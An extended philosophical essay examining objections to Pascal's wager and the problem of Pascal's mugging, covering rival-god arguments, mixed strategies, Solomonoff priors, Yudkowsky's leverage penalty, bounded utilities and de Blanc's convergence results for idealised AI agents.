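Duncan calls the rival-gods objection "ambitious" when it rests only on the claim that a god who favours sceptics has a probability above zero. He rejects this version, although he thinks the wager fails.

He imagines an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. Someone offers a choice of two free lottery tickets. One, called Safe Bet, wins if the drawn marble is black, and the other, Long Shot, wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take Safe Bet. If the prize is a trillion units of happiness, Safe Bet is an even more obvious choice. But if the prize is infinite, the expected utilities are:

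Safe Bet: 0.999999 × ∞ = ∞

Long Shot: 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

Expected utility no longer favours either ticket, which is absurd, so decision theory needs a repair that ranks Safe Bet above Long Shot. Duncan argues that any such repair will also rank gods by probability. An unbeliever who grants that a god who favours sceptics is much less likely than a Christian one is then in the same position as someone holding the Long Shot ticket.

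This seems right as a reply to someone who uses the ambitious objection to defend unbelief. But the objection still works against Pascal's own argument, because he relied on the arithmetic that makes the tickets equal.

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest repair in 1994. When several options have infinite expected utility, he wrote, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". Jeff Jordan, who has long defended the wager, has proposed a similar rule. Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc, since it lacks the kind of foundation that expected utility theory has. The rule also loses part of the appeal of Pascal's argument, which was that the exact probability didn't matter. Pascal had said that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, but a wagerer who follows Schlesinger has to work out which possible god is the most probable.

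### Duncan's inequality

Duncan himself replaces ∞ with H, a finite number large enough to swamp every worldly good. He considers a Christian-favouring god with probability p_c, a sceptic-favouring god with probability p_s, and the case where there is no god. (His full table also has a Muslim-favouring god, but that adds only finite amounts to this comparison.)

| | Christian-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
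|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | H | finite | finite |
| Don't believe | finite | H | finite |

Let *a* be the sum of the finite payoffs in the "believe" row, each multiplied by its probability, and let *b* be the same sum for the other row. Then:

believing: p_c × H + a

not believing: p_s × H + b

Believing is better when the first line is larger than the second, so when (p_c − p_s) × H > b − a. Writing f for b − a and dividing by H gives Duncan's condition:

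p_c − p_s > f / H

This is the rule d × S > c again, with p_c − p_s as the net probability difference. Suppose that giving up an irreligious life means losing 50 units of happiness and H is 10^30. Then p_c has to exceed p_s by only 5 × 10^−29. Since H can be as large as one likes, f / H is practically zero, and belief is the better bet if p_c exceeds p_s by any non-negligible margin. In one of Duncan's examples, p_c is 2 in 100,000 and p_s is 1 in 100,000, so belief is by far the better bet even though there is almost certainly no god of either kind.

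So the wager can still work without infinite utilities, but whether it does depends on which of two very small numbers is larger. Duncan's "modest" objection is that nobody can tell which one is.

The New Testament is testimony for a Christian god, while no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. Duncan thinks this testimony is extremely weak, partly because its writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. But he admits that even extremely weak evidence would satisfy the inequality, so he needs something to offset it.

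Duncan finds it in morality, arguing that a perfect god would not deny people salvation because of an innocent belief. The philosopher Philip Quinn had answered this sort of complaint by saying that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so nobody who misses out has suffered an injustice. Duncan responds with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher has still treated that child unfairly. The moral argument counts against both gods, and Duncan puts the probability of each at a small fraction of 1 per cent at most.

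But he thinks it counts less against the sceptic-favouring god. Pascal addressed people who lack sufficient evidence for belief, and in their position not believing is an intellectual virtue. It would be strange for a perfect god to withhold the evidence and then save only the people who respected its absence, but stranger still to save only those who believed anyway. Scripture therefore favours p_c and morality favours p_s, and Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh the two finely enough to find a difference of 0.001 per cent.

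If the gods in question aren't perfect, the moral argument doesn't apply to them, but neither does the scriptural one, because Christian scripture doesn't describe a morally flawed god.

Duncan's argument depends heavily on his low opinion of the New Testament, which he doesn't defend at length. A reader who thinks the Gospels are fairly good testimony can reasonably put p_c above p_s, and for her the inequality favors belief. But she already has some evidence for Christianity, and Pascal meant to persuade people whom the evidence had left undecided. For those people the modest objection seems strong. It shows that the wagerer can't say which probability is larger, though not that the two are equal. How to act on such an imprecise credence is a problem that extends well beyond religion.

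### Is tradition evidence?

Philosophers have invented many gods to challenge Pascal's wager. James Cargile suggested a god for each real number *x*, who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. Others have proposed gods who care about sidewalk cracks, dead insects or Chardonnay. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Pasternack (2012) adds a god who demands that people wear purple slippers indoors.

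Jordan thinks a wagerer may ignore all of these. They have no living tradition behind them, and generations of inquirers have not examined them, so he calls them "maximally implausible". He compares them to a tossed coin landing on its edge, which sensible gamblers leave out of their calculations.

Whether he is right depends on how much more probable it is that people would worship a certain god for centuries if that god existed than if it didn't. A god who wants belief and can ask for it would probably make itself known, so this likelihood ratio should be somewhat above 1 for a living tradition. By the same reasoning, it counts against the slipper god that nobody has ever heard from it, since such a god would presumably have told someone what it wanted.

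But the ratio can't be very large for most traditions. Many contradict one another yet have lasted for centuries, so long worship must be fairly common even when the god doesn't exist. Most worshippers also had no way to check what they passed on, unlike the people who lived near Troy.

Pasternack makes a related objection to Jordan's description of past generations as our epistemic peers. Pasternack argues that equally intelligent people are epistemic peers only if they also share the same knowledge. Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton, but Newton knew about inertia, which undermines one of Aquinas's proofs of God. For centuries, intelligent people also believed that demons cause disease. Pasternack adds that the wager is supposed to reach atheists, who won't be moved by the religious tradition in any case.

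The absence of a tradition is some evidence against the slipper god, but almost none against the most troublesome rival, the sceptic-favouring god who rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence. That god would have no reason to send a prophet, so we would expect no tradition even if he existed.

Some appeals to tradition concern only which religions come to mind. James Franklin defends the short table by arguing that Pascal was writing for men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that these men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism, and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the Americas, and could easily have imagined further religions. Franklin may well be right about the psychology of Pascal's readers. But an equally thoughtful person in Istanbul would have had a different pair of live options, for reasons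 unrelated to which god exists. A Parisian who relies on the options that are salient to him resembles the students who judged from a fault tree with missing branches.

William Lycan and Schlesinger offer a better reason to favour Pascal's God, which is simplicity. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being implies all the other traditional attributes, while the idea of a slipper god doesn't explain why the god has slippers or why they are purple. This fits the principle that every added detail needs separate support. But it is far from obvious that a perfect being would save only believers. If requiring belief is an extra detail, it needs separate support too, and if Duncan is right about its morality, it conflicts with perfection.

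Pasternack would rather exclude invented gods on grounds that any wagerer must accept. A trickster like the Norse god Loki rewards people on a whim, so nobody can calculate the expected utility of choosing him. A god who saves everyone gives nobody a reason to choose that god over another. Someone who affirms a god that corrupts human reasoning can no longer trust the reasoning that led to the choice. To exclude petty gods, Pasternack appeals to Immanuel Kant's view that practical reason presupposes a universe in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth.

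That last step depends on much of Kant's philosophy, which many atheists reject. His tests also concern whether a wagerer could sensibly *choose* a given god. But an unbeliever can receive the sceptic-favouring god's reward without choosing that god or affirming anything.

### Believing in some god or other

Jordan defends a fairly weak conclusion, an "ecumenical" wager that recommends traditional theism in general over atheism but leaves open which religion to choose. Someone with several infinite prospects and no way to rank them should still pick one, just as the donkey in the old puzzle, standing between two equal bales of hay, should eat from one rather than starve.

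However, the atheist isn't starving if the perverse master is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rival source of infinite reward need not be a god. It could be a machine that gives everyone supreme pleasure, whatever they believe. On its own, such a machine only restores the arithmetical tie, since believers get the pleasure too, and Schlesinger's rule would break that tie in favour of belief. The perverse master is harder to answer because he rewards only people who refuse.

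A wagerer could reply that a god who saves all theists is less arbitrary than one who saves only Christians, and so more probable. Duncan grants some of this, but points out that the wagerer then loses most scriptural support. The scriptures of the revealed religions typically describe a god who favours believers in those scriptures, and rarely describe one who saves every theist and no atheist. The usual philosophical arguments for God, such as the argument from design, have no bearing on who gets into heaven.

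### Tossing a coin for God

The objection that Hájek develops, building on Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, does not need any rival gods. He grants Pascal's table and all of his premises, and then considers a person who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This is a mixed strategy, one that leaves the choice between two acts to chance. Its expected utility is:

1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (some finite amount) = ∞

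This equals the expected utility of wagering for God outright. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, has the same expected utility. Even someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a beer, or takes up devil worship, has some chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞. Every possible act has the same infinite expected utility, so the premises give no reason to prefer belief to anything else. Hájek concludes that the argument is invalid, which is a more serious flaw than a doubtful premise.

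Even a person who rejects Pascal's premises may be unable to use expected utility to choose between her acts. If she gives the premises even a tiny positive probability, all her acts have infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

In reply, Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, considers what happens after the coin lands tails. The person is back where she started, so if it was rational to toss the coin before, it is rational to toss it again. Sooner or later it will land heads, with probability 1, and she will wager for God. Steven Robertson objected that some sequences of gambles don't lead there. Suppose she rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on, and wagers for God only if she rolls a 1. The probability that she never does is

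3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

Kenny Easwaran and Monton then proved that she is certain to succeed if she can roll at uncountably many moments, as many as there are points on a line. They concede that nobody could do this, but say that people should act as an idealised version of themselves would end up acting. The reply still seems weak because it assumes that she will keep gambling, and if every act ties for best, she could just as well stop and do something else.

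It is more promising to change the value of salvation so that half a chance of it is worth less than a whole chance. Hájek works out four ways of doing this, where *p* is again the probability that God exists:

| How to value salvation | What salvation adds if one believes outright | What it adds if one tosses a coin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large finite number, H | p × H | p × H / 2 | a larger prize is always conceivable |
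| An infinite number, ω, that follows ordinary arithmetic | p × ω | p × ω / 2 | ω + 1 is larger, and an infinitesimal p can cancel ω |
| A separate "heavenly" value that outranks all earthly value | p | p / 2 | a third kind of value could outrank heaven |
| The average happiness per unit of time, over all eternity | p | p / 2 | a happier eternity would have a higher average |

Each of these makes the argument valid, but Hájek thinks none is faithful to Pascal, who held that salvation is the best possible thing and that adding to infinity makes no difference. Pascal needs an infinite value that stays the same when 1 is added, so that nothing can improve on salvation, but gets smaller when halved, so that the coin toss is worse. Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. Michael Rota has replied that salvation might be the best thing possible for human beings as they are, even if something greater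 is conceivable. A believer could probably accept that, since the difficulty concerns Pascal's theology and doesn't affect the practical advice.

The number ω in the table comes from the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1970s. Infinite surreal numbers can be halved or added to like any others, and each has an infinitesimal reciprocal, such as 1/ω. If the probability of God is 1/ω, the expected value of salvation is 1/ω × ω = 1, so an ordinary finite pleasure may be worth more.

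Cargile's gods give a reason to take infinitesimal probabilities seriously. As Oppy notes in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, a person can give positive probabilities to an endless list of gods, for example 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and 1/8 to the third. She can't do this with a god for every real number, because there are too many of them. Nearly all must get a probability of zero or an infinitesimal one, and if nothing distinguishes Pascal's God from the others, he gets the same. But an infinitesimal multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so a person who avoids the wager with an infinitesimal probability could witness one miracle after another and never reach a probability of even one in a trillion for God's existence.

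All four of Hájek's repairs rank outright belief above the coin toss because belief gives a higher probability of salvation. For the same reason, they rank a more probable god above a less probable one, so the wagerer must again compare p_c with p_s.

Paul Bartha has tried to answer both objections together. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) he measures every outcome relative to the best one, so salvation counts as 1 and every finite good as 0. Believing outright is then worth p and the coin toss p/2. In later work he added a rule for revising beliefs about gods in rounds, where each god's probability rises or falls in proportion to how well a wager on that god does compared with the average. For example, suppose a jealous god, who saves only its own followers, and a very nice god, who saves everyone, each start with a probability of one half. Wagering on the jealous god is worth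 1, since it brings salvation whichever god exists, and wagering on the nice god is worth 1/2. The average is 3/4, so the jealous god's probability rises to two thirds. After another round it is six sevenths, and it keeps rising towards 1. Bartha shows that jealous gods also win against a wide range of others, including perverse ones.

Oppy doubts that Bartha's rule helps Pascal. Under that rule, a group of gods who each save the followers of any member can beat a lone jealous god if the wagerer starts by treating all the gods evenly. The rule also doesn't apply to a god who saves people for virtuously refusing to wager, because there is no wager on that god.

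The rule has a more basic fault. In the example, it raises the jealous god's probability from one half to six sevenths without any new evidence, purely because that god threatens to exclude the followers of other gods. Bartha follows Pascal in assuming, for the sake of argument, that people may revise their beliefs for practical reasons. Someone who doesn't accept this will see no reason to think a god more likely to exist because it is more dangerous to ignore.

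## Can an enormous threat make up for a tiny probability?

Much of the trouble with Pascal's wager came from its infinite prize, but a finite prize can also be as large as anyone likes. *Pascal's mugging* is a finite version of the wager, in which a stranger backs a small demand with an enormous but hard-to-believe threat or promise. Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Nick Bostrom later wrote a simpler version for a philosophy journal.

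In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring him ten times that amount the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal sensibly answers that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100.

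The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days, so the expected gain from paying is:

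10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet after telling the mugger that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he doesn't discount for risk or delay.

Pascal also names a probability before he hears the promise, which looks like his real mistake. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal had earlier lowered his estimate as the promised sum grew, and that the mugger did not object. If Pascal's probability kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise could tempt him. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for errors in his own expected utilities. But Pascal still needs a reason to think probabilities fall that fast.

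### Numbers that are easy to name

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise. He wants five dollars, or he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, the everyday world is a simulation.) The notation is the computer scientist Donald Knuth's. One arrow means an ordinary power, and each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

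3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes

The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is 3^^^(3^^^3).

To say how improbable his story is, we need a rule for prior probabilities. The best-known general rule comes from Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who published it in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates what we observe. If K is the length in bits of the shortest such program, the hypothesis gets the weight

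2^(−K)

so each additional bit halves it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the rule with two old maxims: Occam's razor, which prefers simple explanations, and Epicurus' principle, which forbids discarding any hypothesis that fits the observations. The length K depends on the programming language, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a theorem that changing the language changes it only by a constant.

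The mugger's story is more complex than it sounds in English. It requires a simulated world, an outer world with vast computers, and an operator who wants five dollars. If describing all this takes 1,000 bits, the story's weight is about 10^−301, so a threat against a googol people (10^100) is negligible.

The mugger can then threaten a googolplex people instead. If the longer description takes another 20 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a million, while the number of victims gains about a googol digits. To compensate, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, but a googolplex can be described in far fewer. The mismatch is far worse with up-arrow notation, where one more symbol turns 3^^^3 into 3^^^^3.

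For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figures don't address the problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he writes that he would happily put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18. A description of about 60 bits is enough to make the probability that low.

Yudkowsky also considered a prior that penalises hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need. This prior would make the mugger's threat improbable enough, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation than real galaxies.

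### An agent that follows the formula

Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, and says he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality. He thinks most people would laugh and treat the mugger as a philosopher trying to make a quick profit. He was worried about an artificial intelligence that actually calculates with Solomonoff's weights. Such a machine has only its instructions, and no separate common sense to check them against. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives might outweigh everything on Earth in its calculations.

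Such a machine would have this problem even without a mugger, because its hypotheses already include some in which its slightest movement decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. Many of the essay's readers replied that the people might be just as likely to die if one pays as if one refuses. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with no bias toward making the two probabilities equal will probably find some difference between them.

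Others thought that paying would attract more muggers. That is a good reason for a person to refuse, but for a machine that literally multiplies probabilities by stakes, the cost of a few thousand more muggers would be trivial beside 3^^^^3 lives. In one reader's better version of the argument, paying false muggers might leave the machine less able to respond to a real one. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a commitment to ignore all blackmail deals with Yudkowsky's mugger, but not with Bostrom's, who offers a trade.

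AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, comes close to the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, and as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developers now train leading AI systems mainly to predict the next piece of text.

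### Sums that never settle

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved that an agent of this general kind may have no expected utilities to compare at all. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an act has possible outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their utilities are 4, 16, 64 and so on. The products are 2, 4, 8 and so on, which add up to infinity. If every second outcome is bad instead of good, the sum is

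2 − 4 + 8 − 16 + …

and the running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10, swinging more widely at every step. The act then has no expected utility, not even an infinite one.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown environment and receives a number back. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far. These probabilities may shrink down the list of programs for the environments, but no faster than some computable rate. The absolute value of the agent's utility function is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried does not converge. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities if and only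 if it is bounded above and below.

The proof uses the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on the list outputs. For any function that a computer can calculate, this maximum exceeds the function's value at infinitely many *n*. (It is related to the "busy beaver" numbers, an example of uncomputable growth.) The probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many environments offer a utility larger than one divided by their probability. Each of them adds a term of size 1 or more, so the sum cannot converge.

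*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns from what it perceives. If the agent's utility can computably exceed any upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If its utility can also fall below any lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More observations don't help, because infinitely many extravagant environments fit any finite record.

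De Blanc says that his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, as if people cared about seeing their families happy and not about their families. He lists several ways to avoid the result: letting utility depend on something else, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, considering fewer environments, or bounding utility, which he thinks may be the simplest.

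The original AIXI has bounded utility, because its rewards come from a limited range and later ones count for less. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy also exists if AIXI has any *continuous* utility function instead, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make hardly any difference. This does not conflict with de Blanc's theorems, because Wyeth and Hutter's agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and a continuous function of such histories is bounded.

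### How many people can control everyone else?

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a threat should become less credible as it gets worse. Yudkowsky objected that in nature, how bad an outcome is doesn't affect how likely it is. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists had to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that anything that would kill so many people must be improbable.

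The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar-sounding assumption with a better rationale, that harm to vast numbers of people has little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky first took this for another arbitrary penalty, then noticed that a counting argument supports it. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so almost all of them must be among the controlled. Yudkowsky later named the result a *leverage penalty*, a prior that makes the claim "you can affect N people" less probable in proportion to N.

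*Pascal's Muggle* makes the count more exact. Suppose each person's fate depends on at most ten big decisions, and at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. A population of N people then has at most 100 × N links between a person and someone who controls that person's fate. Anyone who controls all N fates accounts for N of these links, so at most 100 people can control them all. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N.

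Leaving out the factor of 100, let the prior be 1/N. If the mugger then produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, and N is much larger than L, the probability that he is telling the truth rises to about L/N. If paying would save the N people, its expected value is

(L / N) × N = L lives

For example, if the evidence favours the mugger by a million to one:

| People at stake | Prior probability | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved by paying |
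|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^−12 | about 10^−6 | about a million |
| 10^100 | 10^−100 | 10^−94 | a million |
| a googolplex | 1 / googolplex | a million / googolplex | a million |

So the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to bring better evidence. This removes the main absurdity of the case, but it doesn't yet justify refusing to pay. If he has no evidence, L is 1, and five dollars buys one expected life, a thousand times better than a charity that saves a life for $5,000. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who haggles the price down to a penny and walks away happy. The sum over all possible values of N also doesn't converge, because each value contributes one expected life.

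Yudkowsky applies both penalties, one for the complexity of the mugger's story and one for the number of lives at stake. If the story takes K bits to describe and involves N lives, its prior probability is roughly 2^(−K) / N. Multiplying by the N lives cancels the N, so if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, the expected value of paying is L × 2^(−K) lives. For a 1,000-bit story, million-to-one evidence (about 20 bits) leaves an expected value of about 2^(−980) lives. The mugger would need to provide nearly 1,000 bits of evidence to make paying five dollars worthwhile.

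The counting argument works best when the victims are people who might themselves have been in control. One reader pointed out that the mugger could instead threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. The argument also doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises to benefit only Pascal. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested counting every point at which one event influences others, whether or not it is a person. Something similar would cover Pascal, because he decides about the wallet on only one day in a life of 10^18 days. But reasoning as if one could have been any event in the universe is much less natural than reasoning as if one could have been any person.

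In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects that the penalty is too pessimistic about ordinary influence. Trillions of people may live with the effects of climate change, so we would have to start by giving humanity less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing anything about it. The prior would be that low, but evidence can quickly overcome it. Yudkowsky considers a much more extreme case in which the hundred billion humans who have lived so far determine whether 10^80 future lifetimes happen. He puts the prior at about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence would offset. Looking around a room provides enough evidence if almost nobody except early humans has experiences like ours, because human eyes take in roughly a million bits per second.

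Branwen's other objection is harder to answer. In an infinite universe, everyone could affect N people, however large N is, so the count no longer shows that such influence is rare. Yudkowsky restricts his argument to finite worlds and suggests that infinity may be the problem.

### A miracle that can't convince

The penalty has its strangest consequence when the evidence is overwhelming. In Yudkowsky's example, a Muggle (a person without magic, in the Harry Potter books) assigns a prior probability of one in a googolplex to being able to save a googolplex people. The mugger tears open the sky in blue fire, and passers-by scream. She admits that the mugger is obviously very powerful, but still refuses to believe that he will save that many people for five dollars. To believe him, she would need more than a googol bits of evidence, and a century of sight at a million bits per second would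 give her only about 3 × 10^15. Long before the evidence was strong enough, it would be more probable that her neurons had misfired to produce the whole scene.

A few days later, one of her colleagues finds a simple set of equations that explains dark energy and fits all the telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, if we don't destroy ourselves first. The Muggle rejects the equations for the same reason as before. This seems a more serious objection than the burning sky, because here the penalty interferes with ordinary science. Hanson's rationale would let her accept the equations, since it makes her supposed position improbable rather than the physics. But she would then have to conclude that she isn't really living at the beginning of the history they make possible, which is hardly more comfortable than rejecting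 them.

One reply is that the Muggle should pay, because she has failed to multiply the tiny probability by the number of lives at stake. If the blue fire is a billion times more probable if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, then under the leverage penalty alone, paying saves a billion lives in expectation. Paying would then be a reasonable response to the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", because she would pay while remaining practically certain that the mugger was lying.

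He prefers to say that a person who sees the sky open should doubt her prior. Anyone who puts the odds at a quadrillion to one against something, and soon afterwards sees billion-to-one evidence for it, probably got the original estimate wrong. She should listen to the mugger and think again, instead of mechanically raising a tiny probability to a slightly less tiny one.

The mugger can reply that if evidence with a likelihood ratio of R would bring her to even odds, her prior must already be about 1/R. No evidence she could take in would make R anywhere near as large as 3^^^3, so 3^^^3 / R is still enormous, and she ought to pay him now, before she has seen any miracle. Yudkowsky admits that refusing is logically inconsistent. He defends it by arguing that people with limited computing power can't know everything their assumptions imply, and so may revise a prior when they see a miracle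 but not when somebody asks them to imagine one.

This is good advice for people, but it is less useful for programming a machine because it doesn't specify when the machine should abandon its prior or what should replace it. Yudkowsky could not think of a better prior than the combined penalty, but he still called the problem "wide-open".

### A ceiling on value

The other remedies change the utilities instead of the probabilities. One suggestion in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* was to count any number of identical lives as one life. Far fewer than 3^^^^3 distinct human lives are possible, so most of the mugger's victims would be duplicates. However, the mugger can instead threaten to cause 3^^^^3 units of whatever the person he is mugging considers bad.

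Wei Dai, another participant, proposed giving each person less weight the more information it takes to pick that person out of the universe. This makes the sums converge, but Yudkowsky asked whether putting a giant arrow in orbit pointing at him would make his life more valuable. Dai conceded that this was a serious problem, though the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much.

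A bounded utility function is simpler. Suppose that an agent counts lives one by one up to a ceiling of 10 billion, and counts any larger number as 10 billion. If the mugger has a one in 10^16 chance of telling the truth, his offer is worth at most

10^−16 × 10^10 = 10^−6 lives

At $5,000 per life, that is half a cent. Threatening 3^^^^3 people gains him nothing, because the agent counts them as 10 billion.

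The philosopher Vann McGee gave another argument for a ceiling. As Neel Krishnaswami reported in the same discussion, McGee proved that an agent with unbounded utility who thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Krishnaswami added that a ceiling costs nothing, because any unbounded utility *f* that starts from zero can be replaced by

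g = f / (f + 1)

which ranks outcomes in the same order but never reaches 1. This is right about certain outcomes and wrong about gambles. Compare a sure gain of 1 with an even chance of 9 or nothing. On the original scale the gamble is worth 4.5, so it is better. On the new scale the sure gain is worth 0.5 and the gamble only 0.45.

Such changes may be harmless when they concern a person's own pleasures. Branwen grants that a finite life can hold only so much pleasure, and that another $100,000 would mean little to a billionaire. But he imagines an immortal agent that reaches its ceiling after a million years, finds every further action equally worthless, and starves. That objection applies only to agents that can reach the ceiling, and an agent with a function like g never does, because more is always at least slightly better.

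The moral objection applies to both kinds of ceiling. If *f* counts lives saved in billions, g gives the first billion a value of 1/2 and the tenth billion a value of 1/110, although the people in the tenth billion have just as much to lose. When one reader remarked that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for insensitivity to scale. The reader had only described a feeling, and had said that such feelings often need correcting, but a ceiling would make decisions follow that feeling. Branwen observes that someone whose mission is to relieve all suffering has no obvious place to put the ceiling, since the population may keep growing.

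Nor does a ceiling stop every mugger. A participant in *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* points out that if the bounds are wide enough, the mugging still works. An agent should pay when the probability is greater than the cost divided by the ceiling. At $5,000 per life, five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, so:

ceiling of 10^10 lives: pay if the probability is above 10^−13

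ceiling of 10^15 lives: pay if the probability is above 10^−18

The lower ceiling is only a little above the number of people now alive. Anyone who wants to give full weight to many future generations needs something more like the higher ceiling, and would then pay five dollars to a mugger whose chance of honesty is one in 10^16. The problem is worse for a person who isn't sure whether moral value has a ceiling. If she gives even a 1 per cent chance to the view that it has none, and averages the two views on a common scale, the average has no ceiling either.

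A mugger who stays below the ceiling doesn't need magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, relying on plausible claims about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. If the descendant already counts stakes of that size in full, the ceiling doesn't affect his decision. He then has to estimate how large that chance is and judge whether buying the pint would make the future better or worse.

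## Do opposite threats and promises cancel out?

Soon after Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging*, a reader pointed out that if our world is a simulation whose operators have strange rules, typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might doom multitudes in some outer world. Yet nobody avoids typing them. Not typing them might doom just as many people, and nothing we know connects the letters with one result more than the other. In terms of the candle example, P(favours complying) and P(favours refusing) are equal, so the net probability difference, d, is zero, and multiplying it by 3^^^^3 lives still gives zero.

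The same reader thought the mugger's threat also cancels out this way. But the mugger, unlike the keyboard, has said which choice he will punish, and as someone replied, people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

### What a stranger's word is worth

With an ordinary armed robber, that reply is plainly right. Nobody plans for the possibility that he will shoot only the people who hand over their money, because we know roughly what robbers want. It isn't obvious why a bigger threat should be different. A man who says he has a bomb is less likely to be telling the truth than a man who says he has a pistol, but if he does have a bomb, he is still more likely to use it on people who refuse than on people who comply.

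It helps to ask separately whether the mugger has the power he claims and which choice he would punish if he had it. His words can make it less likely that he has the power and still be evidence about which choice he would punish.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger insists that his word must count at least slightly as evidence that he has magical powers. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that it counts as evidence against his having them. A being who can produce any amount of happiness has little need for Pascal's money, while a swindler has good reason to tell such a story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary man has a one in ten million chance of making this demand, and a man with magical powers has a one in a billion chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1/100, so if Pascal had put the chance that this man has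 such powers at 10^−18, he should lower it to 10^−20 when he hears the demand.

That seems right, but it doesn't make the threat cancel out. Imagine two beings with the power to kill, one who kills if his victim refuses and one who kills if she pays, and suppose that she thinks them equally probable before anyone speaks. Let L be how many times more likely the being who punishes refusal is to say "pay or they die". Once she has heard those words, the odds between the two beings are L to 1, so

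d = q × (L − 1) / (L + 1)

where q is the probability, after the demand, that the man is one of these two beings at all. If q is 10^−20 and the threat is against 10^30 people, the results are:

| L | Net probability difference | Expected lives saved by paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^−21 | 3.3 billion |
| 1.01 | 5 × 10^−23 | 50 million |
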